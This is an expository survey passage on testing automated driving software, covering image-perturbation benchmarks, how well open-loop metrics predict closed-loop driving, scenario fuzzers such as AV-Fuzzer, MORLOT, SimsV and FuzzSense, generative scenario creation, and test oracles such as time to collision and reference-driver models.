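If the two levels of testing agreed, damage to the camera image that worsens a network's results in open loop should also worsen its driving in closed loop. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) provide data for a rough check in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from the literature, kept 32 that leave the scene recognisable, and released them, each with five levels of strength, in a software library called PerturbationDrive.

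At the component level, they tested SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. The score is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the network and the correct answer both give to a class, divided by the area that either gives to it. A perfect result is 1. At the system level, a version of DAVE-2 that controlled both steering and speed drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity's and the Donkey Car's. With five strengths, that makes 50 drives per perturbation and simulator. (Closed-loop tests add a practical constraint here. They had to drop zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, and the simulator needed a new one every 33.)

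| Perturbation | SegFormer, IoU | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (grain) | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Sample pairing (parts of the image blended together) | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
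| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise degraded SegFormer as much as any other perturbation but had almost no effect on the driving. Snow, sharpening and contrast barely affected SegFormer, yet each made DAVE-2 fail often in one of the simulators. Phase scrambling was harmful in all the tests.

The full table has 31 rows with scores at both levels. Calculated from these rows, the rank correlation between SegFormer's IoU and the success rate is 0.04 in Udacity's simulator and −0.31 in the Donkey Car's. The rank correlation between the success rates in the two simulators is 0.57. A tester who knew which perturbations hurt SegFormer could not have usefully predicted which ones would make DAVE-2 fail.

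The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing can't account for all of this, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks. SegFormer has to classify every pixel, so noise in the sky lowers its score, while DAVE-2 may need little more than the edges of the road. A fair comparison would also run DAVE-2 on saved, perturbed images and measure its steering error. The results do show that a good robustness score for one perception network doesn't transfer to another part of the car, which matters to anyone who tests only the perception network of a larger system.

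Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained both networks for one pass over perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather not used in the retraining. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably a misprint, because the paper lists seven failures on 15 roads for the original network, which implies a starting rate of about 50%.

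DAVE-2's new training images came from closed-loop drives. The network steered while a conventional controller with access to the road's layout recorded how it would have steered at each moment. The retraining data therefore included correct steering for the off-centre positions the network had driven into, as well as images from two new roads. After retraining, the success rate in clear weather rose from 64% to 78%. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the perturbations, because no version was retrained on the same roads with clean images.

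The retrained DAVE-2 also weaved more, which an open-loop average would not have shown. Its jitter, which measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, rose from 2.3% to 5.2% in clear weather and also rose in every other condition except fog.

### Current end-to-end models

The end-to-end models that researchers compare today plan a path for the next few seconds instead of outputting a single steering angle. Researchers have standard benchmarks for testing these models both on their own and in closed-loop driving.

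*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that nuScenes, the older open-loop benchmark, scores a path mostly by how closely it matches the one the human driver took. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions. It has the same flaw as the steering error on the miniature car. For example, it counts overtaking a parked van one second later than the human did as a mistake.

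Displacement error predicts closed-loop driving badly. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared it with results from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator, across many planners and found almost no correlation. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models in open and closed loop on scenarios rebuilt from real traffic. VAD had the smallest open-loop error, at 0.89 m, but UniAD drove best in closed loop, completing 47% of the scenarios, though AD-MLP came last in both tests.

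A better scoring method can bring open-loop results closer to closed-loop ones. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that still uses recordings, but checks whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress, instead of comparing it with the human driver's. The other cars keep to their recorded movements whatever the model plans. This score correlated more closely with nuPlan's closed-loop results than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. The correlation rose further when the researchers cut the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4, about the length of the planned path, as one would expect if errors need time to build up.

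NAVSIM's second version tries to capture some of the difference between network tests and closed-loop driving. It scores four seconds of driving from the recording, then four more from pre-rendered views of places near the original route. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports that these scores correlate strongly with those from eight-second closed-loop runs.

The most widely used closed-loop benchmark is Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collected published results for 15 methods and found eight with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90. Multiplying just three parts of the NAVSIM score did equally well:

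no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × progress

The other two parts, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, added little because nearly all current methods do well on them.

A correlation of 0.90 is much higher than any Ul Haq and colleagues found, but it comes from only eight methods, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 0.98. It also allows errors at the top of the ranking, where they matter most. If the open-loop ranking swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down to eighth, the correlation would still be 0.90, but the open-loop winner would only be second best in closed-loop driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that such inversions remain and advises treating NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) is stricter and counts open-loop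 scores only as auxiliary indicators.

These correlations also compare whole models over many scenes, so they can help a developer choose between two models. Fuzzing for the particular scenarios in which one model crashes requires network tests and closed-loop driving to agree on each scenario. Ul Haq and colleagues measured that agreement and did not find it.

Closed-loop scores can also be flawed. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are each about 150 m long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), and a car at 30 km/h covers that in 18 seconds. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found errors in how the benchmark calculates comfort. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. After they corrected the calculation, the correlation fell to 0.06, and the apparent trade-off between driving well and driving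 comfortably disappeared when they compared models at the same speed.

Nearly all of this work concerns models meant to drive through cities on their own, but driver assistance has begun to appear in it. *Lao Siji* (2026) ran openpilot's shipped model, with its weights unchanged, on NAVSIM and on closed-loop benchmarks built from reconstructed real scenes, including AlpaSim. Openpilot doesn't follow a route, so the researchers had to pass each benchmark's navigation commands to it as if the driver were asking for a turn. In AlpaSim, the model's steering and braking affected its later input, but the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements. A car behind it would not slow down if it braked harder than the original driver had.

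## How a fuzzer generates and improves driving scenarios

A driving fuzzer has to trigger failures in few attempts because each attempt is a closed-loop run that can take minutes. The simplest fuzzer generates scenarios at random. Most others score each run by how close it came to a failure and build new scenarios from the ones that came closest. This is worthwhile only if it finds more failures, or more varied ones, than random generation does in the same simulation time.

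### Writing a scenario down

Before a program can vary a scenario, its developers have to encode it by deciding which properties can change and over what range. A list of values, such as the 32 that Ul Haq and colleagues used, is enough for a fixed scene. If other cars manoeuvre during the run, each car needs a schedule, such as "accelerate to 50 mph, move to the left lane, move back".

The encoding limits what the fuzzer can find. If no value in the list represents a trailer, the fuzzer cannot reveal that the software fails to detect trailers. Adding values allows the fuzzer to find more failures, but the same number of runs is then spread over a much larger scenario space.

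Developers also use the encoding to keep scenarios valid. AutoFuzz, for example, takes its rules from the grammar of the simulator's programming interface, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for industry. The simulator can therefore run every scenario AutoFuzz generates, though the scenarios would not necessarily occur on a road. Practitioners liked AutoFuzz but couldn't yet use it at scale, because many of their scenarios were recordings that their tools could not freely modify.

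### One generation by hand

Suppose a slower car ahead in the next lane cuts in front of the ego vehicle. Three numbers describe the scenario: the gap g at the start, the speed difference d, and the time t when the other car changes lanes. The ego vehicle ignores the other car until t, takes one second to react, and then brakes at 2 m/s² until the speeds match.

The gap shrinks by d metres per second for t + 1 seconds. Braking then takes d/2 seconds, during which the gap shrinks at d/2 on average. So

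smallest gap = g − d(t + 1) − d²/4

A result below zero means a collision. A real fuzzer has no such formula and must run the simulator to get this number. The number serves as its fitness function, the score used to decide which scenarios to keep, and here a lower score is better.

| Scenario | Gap at start | Speed difference | Lane change after | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | 6 m/s | 2 s | 13 m |
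| B | 30 m | 4 m/s | 3 s | 10 m |
| C | 50 m | 4 m/s | 1 s | 38 m |
| D | 25 m | 2 m/s | 1 s | 20 m |
| Child of A and B | 30 m | 6 m/s | 2 s | 3 m |
| Child after mutation | 30 m | 6 m/s | 3 s | −3 m |

The fuzzer draws scenarios A to D at random, runs them, and selects A and B as parents because they came closest to a collision. It then creates a child scenario with the gap from B and the other two values from A, in which the cars miss each other by only 3 m. Next, it mutates one value at random, which delays the lane change by a second, and the cars collide. The fuzzer records the crash and starts the next generation from its best scenarios.

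If the mutation had instead delayed the lane change to four seconds, the gap would have reached zero before the brakes came on. The score would be −9 m, which counts as better than −3 m, but this system could not have avoided the crash however hard it braked. In the −3 m case, braking at a little over 3 m/s² would have prevented the crash. A search guided only by this score tends to find crashes from which developers learn little about the software, so they have to restrict the scenarios or check afterwards who was to blame.

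Random search is good enough when crashes are common, as in this example. If the gap can be 20 to 60 m, the speed difference 0 to 8 m/s and the moment 0 to 4 seconds, about 11% of random scenarios end in a collision. Random search would then need nine or ten runs on average to find one, only slightly more than the six in the table, which included a lucky mutation. If only one scenario in 10,000 caused a crash and each run took 3.6 minutes, random search would need 25 days on average. Guided search can shorten this if near misses lie close to crashes in the scenario space. It helps little if the failure comes without near misses to guide it, for instance when the software drops a single message.

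### AV-Fuzzer

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, applied this loop to Apollo. Their fuzzer changes only what the other vehicles do. Its score comes from the safety potential

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance a vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. At 15 m/s and 3 m/s², stopping takes 37.5 m. With 30 m free, δ is −7.5 m. This isn't yet a collision, since the car can brake harder or the vehicle ahead can move on, but it ranks the run as more dangerous than one with δ at +5 m.

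The fuzzer measures δ four times a second, both along the road and sideways, and scores the whole run by the lowest value. It then works as follows:

1. It generates random schedules of manoeuvres for the other vehicles, all of which start at a safe distance.
2. It runs each scenario with Apollo driving and calculates the score.
3. With a probability of 0.4, it swaps a vehicle and its whole schedule between two scenarios.
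4. With a probability of 0.3, it replaces one manoeuvre at one moment with another.
5. It selects scenarios for the next generation by "roulette", so that a more dangerous scenario has a higher chance but a weak one sometimes survives too.

The last step keeps some variety, because a harmless scenario may contain one useful manoeuvre. (Roulette selection favours high scores, while δ is low in dangerous runs, so the program must convert one into the other. Li and colleagues don't give the conversion.)

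One of the two additions to this standard genetic algorithm is a local fuzzer. When a scenario comes close to a violation, the local fuzzer pauses the main search, fills a new population with copies of that scenario, and mutates them at twice the usual rate. In the experiments, it ran for five generations. The best variant then returns to the main population.

The second addition restarts the search when it gets stuck, which the fuzzer detects by comparing the current score with the average of the last five generations. To restart, the fuzzer draws 1,000 random scenarios and keeps those whose planned vehicle paths differ most from everything tried before. This comparison takes almost no computing time because it needs no simulation.

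To keep the traffic physically possible, Li and colleagues allowed only three kinds of manoeuvre: changing speed, following the lane and changing lane. The simulator, LGSVL, carried these out with its model of vehicle physics, so no car could jump sideways. The traffic may still not resemble human driving. The permitted target speeds went up to 41 m/s (148 km/h), apparently on the city road as well.

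### Did it beat random search?

Li and colleagues compared a fuzzer with two baselines, giving each method ten hours of simulation on a motorway and ten on a city road. One baseline chose manoeuvres at random. The other used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to a crash. Li and colleagues then continued the search to 200 hours and grouped the failures by type.

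| Method | Violations, motorway, 10 hours | Violations, city, 10 hours | Kinds of failure, 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 3.6 minutes per run, ten hours allows only about 167 runs. Li and colleagues report no repeated trials, so luck could have affected the totals. If the violations were independent, 13 against 1 would be very hard to explain by chance. The result of 13 against 5 is less certain, because a fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 18 tosses about 5% of the time. AV-Fuzzer also took 162 minutes to find its first violation in the city and 177 on the motorway, more than a quarter of the time allowed in each case.

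The number of kinds of violation is stronger evidence than the total, because a fuzzer can inflate the total with small variations on one crash. AV-Fuzzer found all five kinds in the first 20 hours. The next 180 hours added 46 violations but no new kind, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of saturation. Their conclusion applies only to these two roads and three kinds of manoeuvre, and to categories they drew up themselves. Apollo could still have had many faults that appear only in scenarios this encoding cannot express.

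### What it found in Apollo

The tests used Apollo 3.5 and a 2019 version of LGSVL. Li and colleagues traced the five kinds of failure to different parts of the software.

| What happened | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| A car overtook Apollo, cut in closely and slowed down; Apollo hit it from behind | Apollo didn't predict the cut-in and slowed too late |
| Apollo planned a long curve around two slow cars, stayed between lanes when they sped up, and hit one | The planner kept to its old path although Apollo had detected both cars |
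| A slow car drifted into Apollo's lane; Apollo hit it | The prediction was wrong, or the planner tried to overtake despite a correct one |
| The car ahead hit a stationary car and stopped dead; Apollo hit it from behind | Apollo was too close: it had 7.3 m left and needed 8.75 m |
| Two cars drove side by side; Apollo treated them as one car in the next lane and hit the other | Perception merged the two cars |

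A test of the perception network on labelled images could have found the last failure if the images had included two cars that close together, but not the second, where perception worked and the plan was out of date. The third failure had two causes. In one run Apollo estimated the drifting car's speed as 0 m/s when it was 4.56 m/s, and in another the prediction was right but the planner began to overtake anyway.

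Three of the five involve cut-ins or following the car ahead, which a driver-assistance system also has to handle. Overtaking two cars on a path the software chooses is a task for a higher level of automation. The first failure also resembles a real crash in Fremont, California, where a Pony.ai test car ran into a Tesla that had overtaken it and merged into its lane.

Apollo has changed since, but researchers still use AV-Fuzzer as a baseline. For example, *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a new fuzzer with AV-Fuzzer, random testing and one other tool on Apollo 7.0.

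### Replacing some of the simulations

Since the simulator takes nearly all the time, a fuzzer can try to predict a run's result with a fast model, called a surrogate, instead of simulating the run. The formula in the cut-in example is a simple surrogate that an engineer could write by hand. More often, a program fits a statistical model or small neural network to the completed runs and improves it as more runs finish.

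*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) sorts 14 papers by how they use surrogates. In seven, one surrogate replaces the system during the search, and the simulator runs only the final candidates. In three, the surrogate filters out scenarios with no prospect of a good score, and the simulator runs the rest. The other four use several surrogates at once. The fuzzer accepts their predictions for a scenario if they agree and runs the simulator if they differ widely.

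A filter that rejects four out of five candidates lets a fuzzer consider about 830 scenarios in the time AV-Fuzzer needed for 167. But the surrogate learns from a few hundred runs at most and tends to miss abrupt changes in the outcome between them. For example, a fusion rule might ignore the radar only when two estimates differ by a certain amount. The surrogate could easily predict that a scenario triggering this rule is harmless, and the filter would then discard it without anyone learning that it leads to a crash.

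A fair comparison with random search also has to count the simulations used to train the surrogate. The number of system runs includes those simulations but not the time spent fitting the surrogate, so total time is the better measure.

### Several goals at once, and learning during the run

A single score can hide a near-failure if the car can fail in several ways. If a fuzzer adds the car's distance from a pedestrian and its distance from the lane edge, a run that nearly hits the pedestrian in the middle of the lane may score no better than one that comes only moderately close to both. Many-objective search keeps a separate score for each requirement and, for each one, looks for at least one scenario that breaks it. *PCLA* (2025), a paper on testing driving agents in CARLA, describes SAMOTA, a tool in which Ul Haq's team combined this search with surrogates.

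The same team's MORLOT combined many-objective search with reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm fixes a whole scenario before the run, while MORLOT changes the scene as the run goes on. It can choose from 17 small actions, such as making the car in front accelerate slightly, moving a pedestrian or thickening the fog. For each requirement it keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward an action a will bring in a situation s. After each action it updates the value:

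Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, which grows as the car gets closer to breaking the requirement. The maximum is the best value in the next situation s′, γ discounts this future reward, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. MORLOT then finds which of the unbroken requirements is closest to being broken and takes its next action from that requirement's table.

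Ul Haq's team reported that MORLOT beat random generation. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), using the same driving network, TransFuser, and the same three routes in CARLA. They ran each method 20 times per route, for four hours each time.

The original code had an option that changed how the program detected collisions. By default, the random generator counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, so it missed many collisions in which that distance came close to zero without reaching it. With the other setting, the simulator's collision sensors reported the crash.

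| Average violations in four hours | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random, collisions from sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random, collisions from distances | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

With sensors, random generation did as well as MORLOT. The apparent advantage had come from the way the program counted crashes.

MORLOT's tables are a likely reason it performed poorly. It describes each situation with 19 variables, including positions, speeds and weather, and a table helps only if nearly the same situation comes up again, which seldom happens in four hours. Li and colleagues had given the same reason for choosing a genetic algorithm. Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations, and gave it a single goal. They report that this version learned an effective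 strategy in most of their test scenarios and significantly outperformed random testing, but this is evidence only for reinforcement learning with one goal at a time.

### Signals from inside the system

AV-Fuzzer and MORLOT observe only what happens on the road. A fuzzer can also read the messages that the driving software's modules send each other and look for mistakes that haven't caused a crash yet. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes SimsV, a tool that does this with Apollo 7.0, a version from December 2021. SimsV compares the obstacles Apollo reports with those in the simulated scene, separately for the camera, the lidar and the fused result.

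SimsV starts from ten scenes with one obstacle each. In each round, it takes a scene and adds, removes, moves or turns an obstacle, swaps two, or changes the speed of one. If the score improves, the new scene joins the queue for further changes. Pham and colleagues tried two scores, the average number of obstacles Apollo missed and the number of neurons that the new scene activated but its parent did not.

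Neuron coverage again guided the search poorly. Over 300 scenes, coverage of the lidar network rose only from 81% to 83%, and the search placed most obstacles to the left of the car. Scenes that activated new neurons did not have more missed obstacles than other scenes. Recording neuron activations also slowed the simulator to a fifth of its normal speed, so an unguided search could in principle have run about five times as many scenes. Comparing lists of obstacles is much faster because Apollo's modules already publish those lists.

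Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 rounds of five seconds each, then picked those with mistakes close to the car's path and let them continue for up to 45 seconds. This way, they spent little time on harmless scenes. In the median neuron-guided round with camera and lidar combined, Apollo detected pedestrians in about 30% of frames, compared with 80% for cars.

The longer runs described include eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four turns into a wrong lane. (These add up to 13, although the reported total is 11 rounds.) In one collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of the frames during four seconds of driving. It planned a new path while the pedestrian was missing from its list of detected objects, so the plan didn't account for them. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, too late to stop. A tester who saw only the 45% detection rate would not have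 known that the gaps occurred while Apollo was replanning. In other runs, Apollo missed obstacles without consequences.

To keep the scenes plausible, SimsV allows at most 15 obstacles and no overlaps, and LGSVL makes pedestrians and vehicles follow traffic rules. Pham and colleagues report no comparison with random changes, so their experiment shows that perception faults in Apollo can lead to crashes, but not that either score helped find them. The fuzzer that Zhong and colleagues built for openpilot makes more targeted use of internal signals. It looks for runs in which one sensor is right but the fused estimate is wrong.

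### Changing sensor data instead of traffic

A fuzzer can also alter the sensor data instead of the traffic. *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that connects different fuzzers to one driving system, with a lidar fuzzer as its first component. The researchers tested it on Autoware in the AWSIM simulator.

The lidar fuzzer adds a cloud of false points on an imaginary plane at a chosen distance from the sensor. A "mask" sets the points' position, number and spread, and it stays the same throughout a run. The fuzzer first records a normal drive for comparison, then repeats the scenario with different masks. It steps through a grid of mask settings and doesn't use earlier results to choose the next mask.

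False points about 30 metres away and outside the lane had no dangerous effect. When Roberts and colleagues moved them into the car's path, Autoware planned to slow down. When the points were just in front of the car, it stopped and could not continue because the phantom obstacle blocked the road.

Roberts and colleagues call this a vulnerability, but the test shows only that nothing in this setup, which used lidar for perception, corrected a false reading. The software didn't necessarily handle its input wrongly, because a car that relies on lidar should brake for an obstacle in the lidar data. Sensor fuzzing is therefore more interesting for systems with several sensors, where data from a second sensor could conflict with the false reading.

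Realism is harder to ensure for false sensor points than for traffic. FuzzSense spreads the points across one plane, so that none blocks another, and keeps them within the sensor's range. But it does not require them to match what a real cause, such as spray, a defect or an attacker's laser, would produce on a road. Roberts and colleagues say they did not set out to measure fuzzing performance, and they make no comparison with random masks.

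### Scenarios from language models

Researchers now also use generative models to create scenarios. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies, 77 of which had appeared since 2023. Large language models were the most common, used in 33 studies, followed by diffusion models in 28 and generative adversarial networks in 16. All but one of the language-model studies used existing models without further training.

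A language model can turn a sentence such as "a van reverses out of a driveway in the rain" into values or code for a simulator. This gives the search a better starting point than random numbers, because the model was trained on text about how traffic behaves. The model can also produce roads that don't connect or cars that start inside each other, so its output needs checking.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) describes a pipeline of language models that turns the crash records companies file with NHTSA into scenarios for the MetaDrive simulator. The tester sets conditions that the scenarios must fit. The paper reports failures of the tested system within 20 scenarios. Real crashes make the situations credible, though a model still supplies the missing details. Testing 20 random scenarios for comparison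 would take little computation, and the result is impressive only to the extent that they would find fewer failures.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model after the fuzzing. Given a crash, the tool extracts a pattern describing its cause, such as another car's route crossing the ego vehicle's. The language model suggests variations in the vehicles, routes and weather that should preserve this pattern, and fixed rules turn these suggestions into scenarios. Developers can rerun the scenarios after changing the software to check whether the fault is gone. This division of work is sensible because the model adds variety and the rules keep its suggestions in a form the simulator accepts.

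### Traffic and images from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate new data that resemble recordings, such as the paths of cars at a junction. During training, a program adds noise to the recorded data, and the model learns to remove it step by step. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce new paths for simulated traffic.

Ordinary traffic rarely causes crashes, so testers steer the generation, for instance by shifting the other cars' paths slightly towards the ego vehicle at each step. If they steer too strongly, the cars stop behaving like those in the recordings. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), DiffScene therefore limits how adversarial the traffic may become. A path that resembles recorded data may still be impossible for a car's tyres to follow, so a separate model of vehicle motion has to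 check it.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained one diffusion model on traffic and used it both to plan the ego vehicle's path and to generate dangerous situations for other planners. In closed-loop runs in nuPlan, the generated scenarios exposed failures that the standard benchmark had not. These tests could reveal only planning failures, not mistakes in perception or fusion, because nuPlan gives planners the surrounding vehicles as data instead of camera images.

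Other studies in Song and colleagues' survey generate or alter camera images, for example by turning a clear road into a foggy one. Some use generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that a second network, trained to spot fakes, can't tell from real ones. An altered image must keep the road in the same place, or the car will steer for a bend that doesn't exist. In a closed loop, the fog must also look much the same from one frame to the next. Whether such images are realistic enough depends on the simulator as well as the generator.

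*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates sequences of errors in the car's observations that are meant to cause collisions, and proposes three measures for judging such a generator. The failure rate is the share of its simulations that end in a collision. Density measures how well the simulations match the most common failures, and coverage measures how much of the variety of failures they include. A generator that produced the same crash every time would have a perfect failure rate but very low coverage. Density and coverage both require knowing the true distribution of failures, which the researchers estimated with random simulations. The random simulations must produce enough crashes for comparison, so a generator is hardest to check on rare failures, where testers need it most.

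## Deciding what counts as a failure

A fuzzing campaign can produce thousands of runs, too many for people to watch, so a program has to decide which ones failed, using a rule that testers call an oracle. A fitness function ranks runs from harmless to dangerous, whereas an oracle classifies each as a pass or a failure. The oracle can pass a run in which the software made a serious mistake, or report a failure when the software did nothing wrong.

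### Collisions and near misses

The simplest oracle reports any contact between the ego vehicle and something else. It misses every mistake that doesn't lead to a collision, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement. It also reports no failure when the car never moves. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore checks separately for immobility and reports a car that stands still for 60 seconds without a reason such as a red light.

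The collision oracle also reports crashes that other road users cause. Kim, Liu and colleagues tested their oracle by sending a fast vehicle into the back of the ego vehicle in 100 different scenarios, and it reported all 100 crashes, as they wanted. But under the same rule, it would count as a failure if the car were hit while waiting at a red light.

Near-miss oracles catch some of the mistakes that end well. Most use time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds:

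time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, so a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s give six seconds. A tester might report a failure in every run where it falls below 1.5 seconds. That rule would wrongly include a car that creeps up to a queue at 1 m/s, because its time to collision is one second when it is a metre away. The rule would also miss a car that follows another at 30 m/s with only 5 m between them. Their closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, but the car behind will crash if the one in front brakes hard.

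Another measure is the braking needed to avoid contact, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. For the creeping car, this is a harmless 0.5 m/s². *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, defines an "imminent collision risk" as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent a crash. Tailgating needs its own rule, such as a minimum following distance. The original 2021 version of the regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, required a time gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 m.

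### Lanes, traffic laws and driving quality

A lane-departure oracle reports a car that strays more than a set distance from the centre of its lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide touches the line when its centre is 0.85 m off. With the 1.5 m limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used, the oracle would not report this car until its side was 0.65 m into the next lane. Whatever the limit, the oracle misses a car that weaves within it and reports a car that deliberately leaves its lane to pass an obstacle.

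Testers can turn traffic laws into oracles by writing them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. LawBreaker, a fuzzer published in 2022, takes its specifications from traffic laws. The following-distance rule could look like this:

G (d < m → F[0,5] d ≥ m)

Here d is the gap and m is the minimum distance. G means "at every moment" and F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five seconds". If the gap is too small, the car therefore has five seconds (an example value) to restore it. Without this allowance, every close cut-in by another driver would count as a violation by the ego vehicle.

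The formula also gives a score for how much a run passes or fails by. Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead at 60 km/h, and the gap grows to 24 m in the next five seconds. If m stays at 26.7 m, the run breaks the rule by 2.7 m. If the gap had grown to 30 m, the run would have passed by 3.3 m. A fuzzer can use this margin as its fitness function and look for scenarios that lower it.

An oracle based on traffic law misses driving that is dangerous but lawful, and it reports justified offences, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a crash. Someone also has to replace phrases like "a safe distance" with numbers. Such an oracle can be too strict for driver assistance. For example, it would fail a lane-centring system for running a red light, even though stopping at lights is not part of lane centring. UN Regulation No. 171 accepts that an assistance system may not be able to follow every country's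 traffic rules and relies on the driver to compensate.

Driving quality is vaguer still. Kim, Liu and colleagues calculate it as

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/m)

where A, B and T count the frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. O and U count those in which the car turned more or less sharply than it had steered, m is now the smallest distance to another road user, and c is a weight. They use this score to guide the search and leave the verdict to other oracles, which is wise. Braking counts as hard from 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration of gravity). A car that saves a pedestrian by braking at 0.8 g for one second would lose 20 points in a simulator that runs at 20 frames per second. On the other hand, a car that smoothly follows a fake lane marking onto the pavement could get a good score, as they point out themselves.

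### Comparing two runs

Even when nobody can say how a car should have behaved, a tester may know that two runs should have ended the same way. For example, a developer can run the old and new versions of the software through the same scenarios and look for those in which the car crashes only with the new version. This method suits frequent updates and doesn't require a definition of good driving, but it misses every fault that both versions share.

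A tester can also run the same software in two scenarios that differ only in a way that shouldn't matter. If the smallest gap is 14 m behind a blue car and 6 m behind an otherwise identical red one, something is probably wrong, even though neither run ended in a collision. DeepTest applied this idea to single images, and this method extends it to whole drives.

Both comparisons need a tolerance, because even two good closed-loop runs drift apart after a small difference in braking. Comparing outcomes, such as the smallest gap, therefore makes more sense than comparing positions at each moment. Simulations that give different results when repeated also cause false alarms.

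### Crashes nobody could avoid

The main objection to fuzzing is that a fuzzer that controls all the other cars can always cause crashes that the driver-assistance software cannot avoid.

Kim, Liu and colleagues tried to rule these out when generating scenarios. Other road users start at least a few metres from one another, vehicles go no faster than 20 mph and pedestrians no faster than 6 mph. These limits can't exclude a pedestrian who emerges from behind a stopped lorry, and they don't show who is to blame for a collision. The defects the researchers list include Autoware's failure to avoid reckless vehicles that hit it from the side or from behind, though few human drivers could avoid them either.

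A better reply is to put a reference driver, a simple model of a careful human, in the same situation. If the reference driver would also have crashed, the tester sets the run aside. Suppose the ego vehicle closes at 10 m/s on a car that cuts in and then holds its speed. The reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The distance needed is

10 × 0.75 + 10² / (2 × 7.6) = 7.5 + 6.6 = 14.1 m

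A crash after a cut-in at 12 m was therefore unavoidable for this driver, and one after a cut-in at 25 m was avoidable.

The reaction time and braking force match a model in Annex 3 of Regulation 157, but the calculation leaves out two of the model's delays. In the figures usually quoted for that model, the driver first takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, which adds 4 m. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, which adds another 2.9 m if it builds up evenly, for a total of 21 m.

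| Gap at the cut-in | Reaction and braking only (14.1 m) | With perception and brake build-up (21 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Collision | Collision |
| 18 m | No collision | Collision |
| 25 m | No collision | No collision |

The verdicts at 12 m and 25 m stay the same, but the verdict reverses for any gap between about 14 m and 21 m. The starting time matters as much. The model driver can react once the other car has moved noticeably away from the middle of its lane. A tester who starts timing a second later, perhaps when the car crosses the line, begins with a gap 10 m smaller and will excuse crashes that the model driver would have avoided.

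The regulation relies on this distinction. According to the United Nations, an active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* says the regulation provides two models for telling preventable motorway situations from unpreventable ones.

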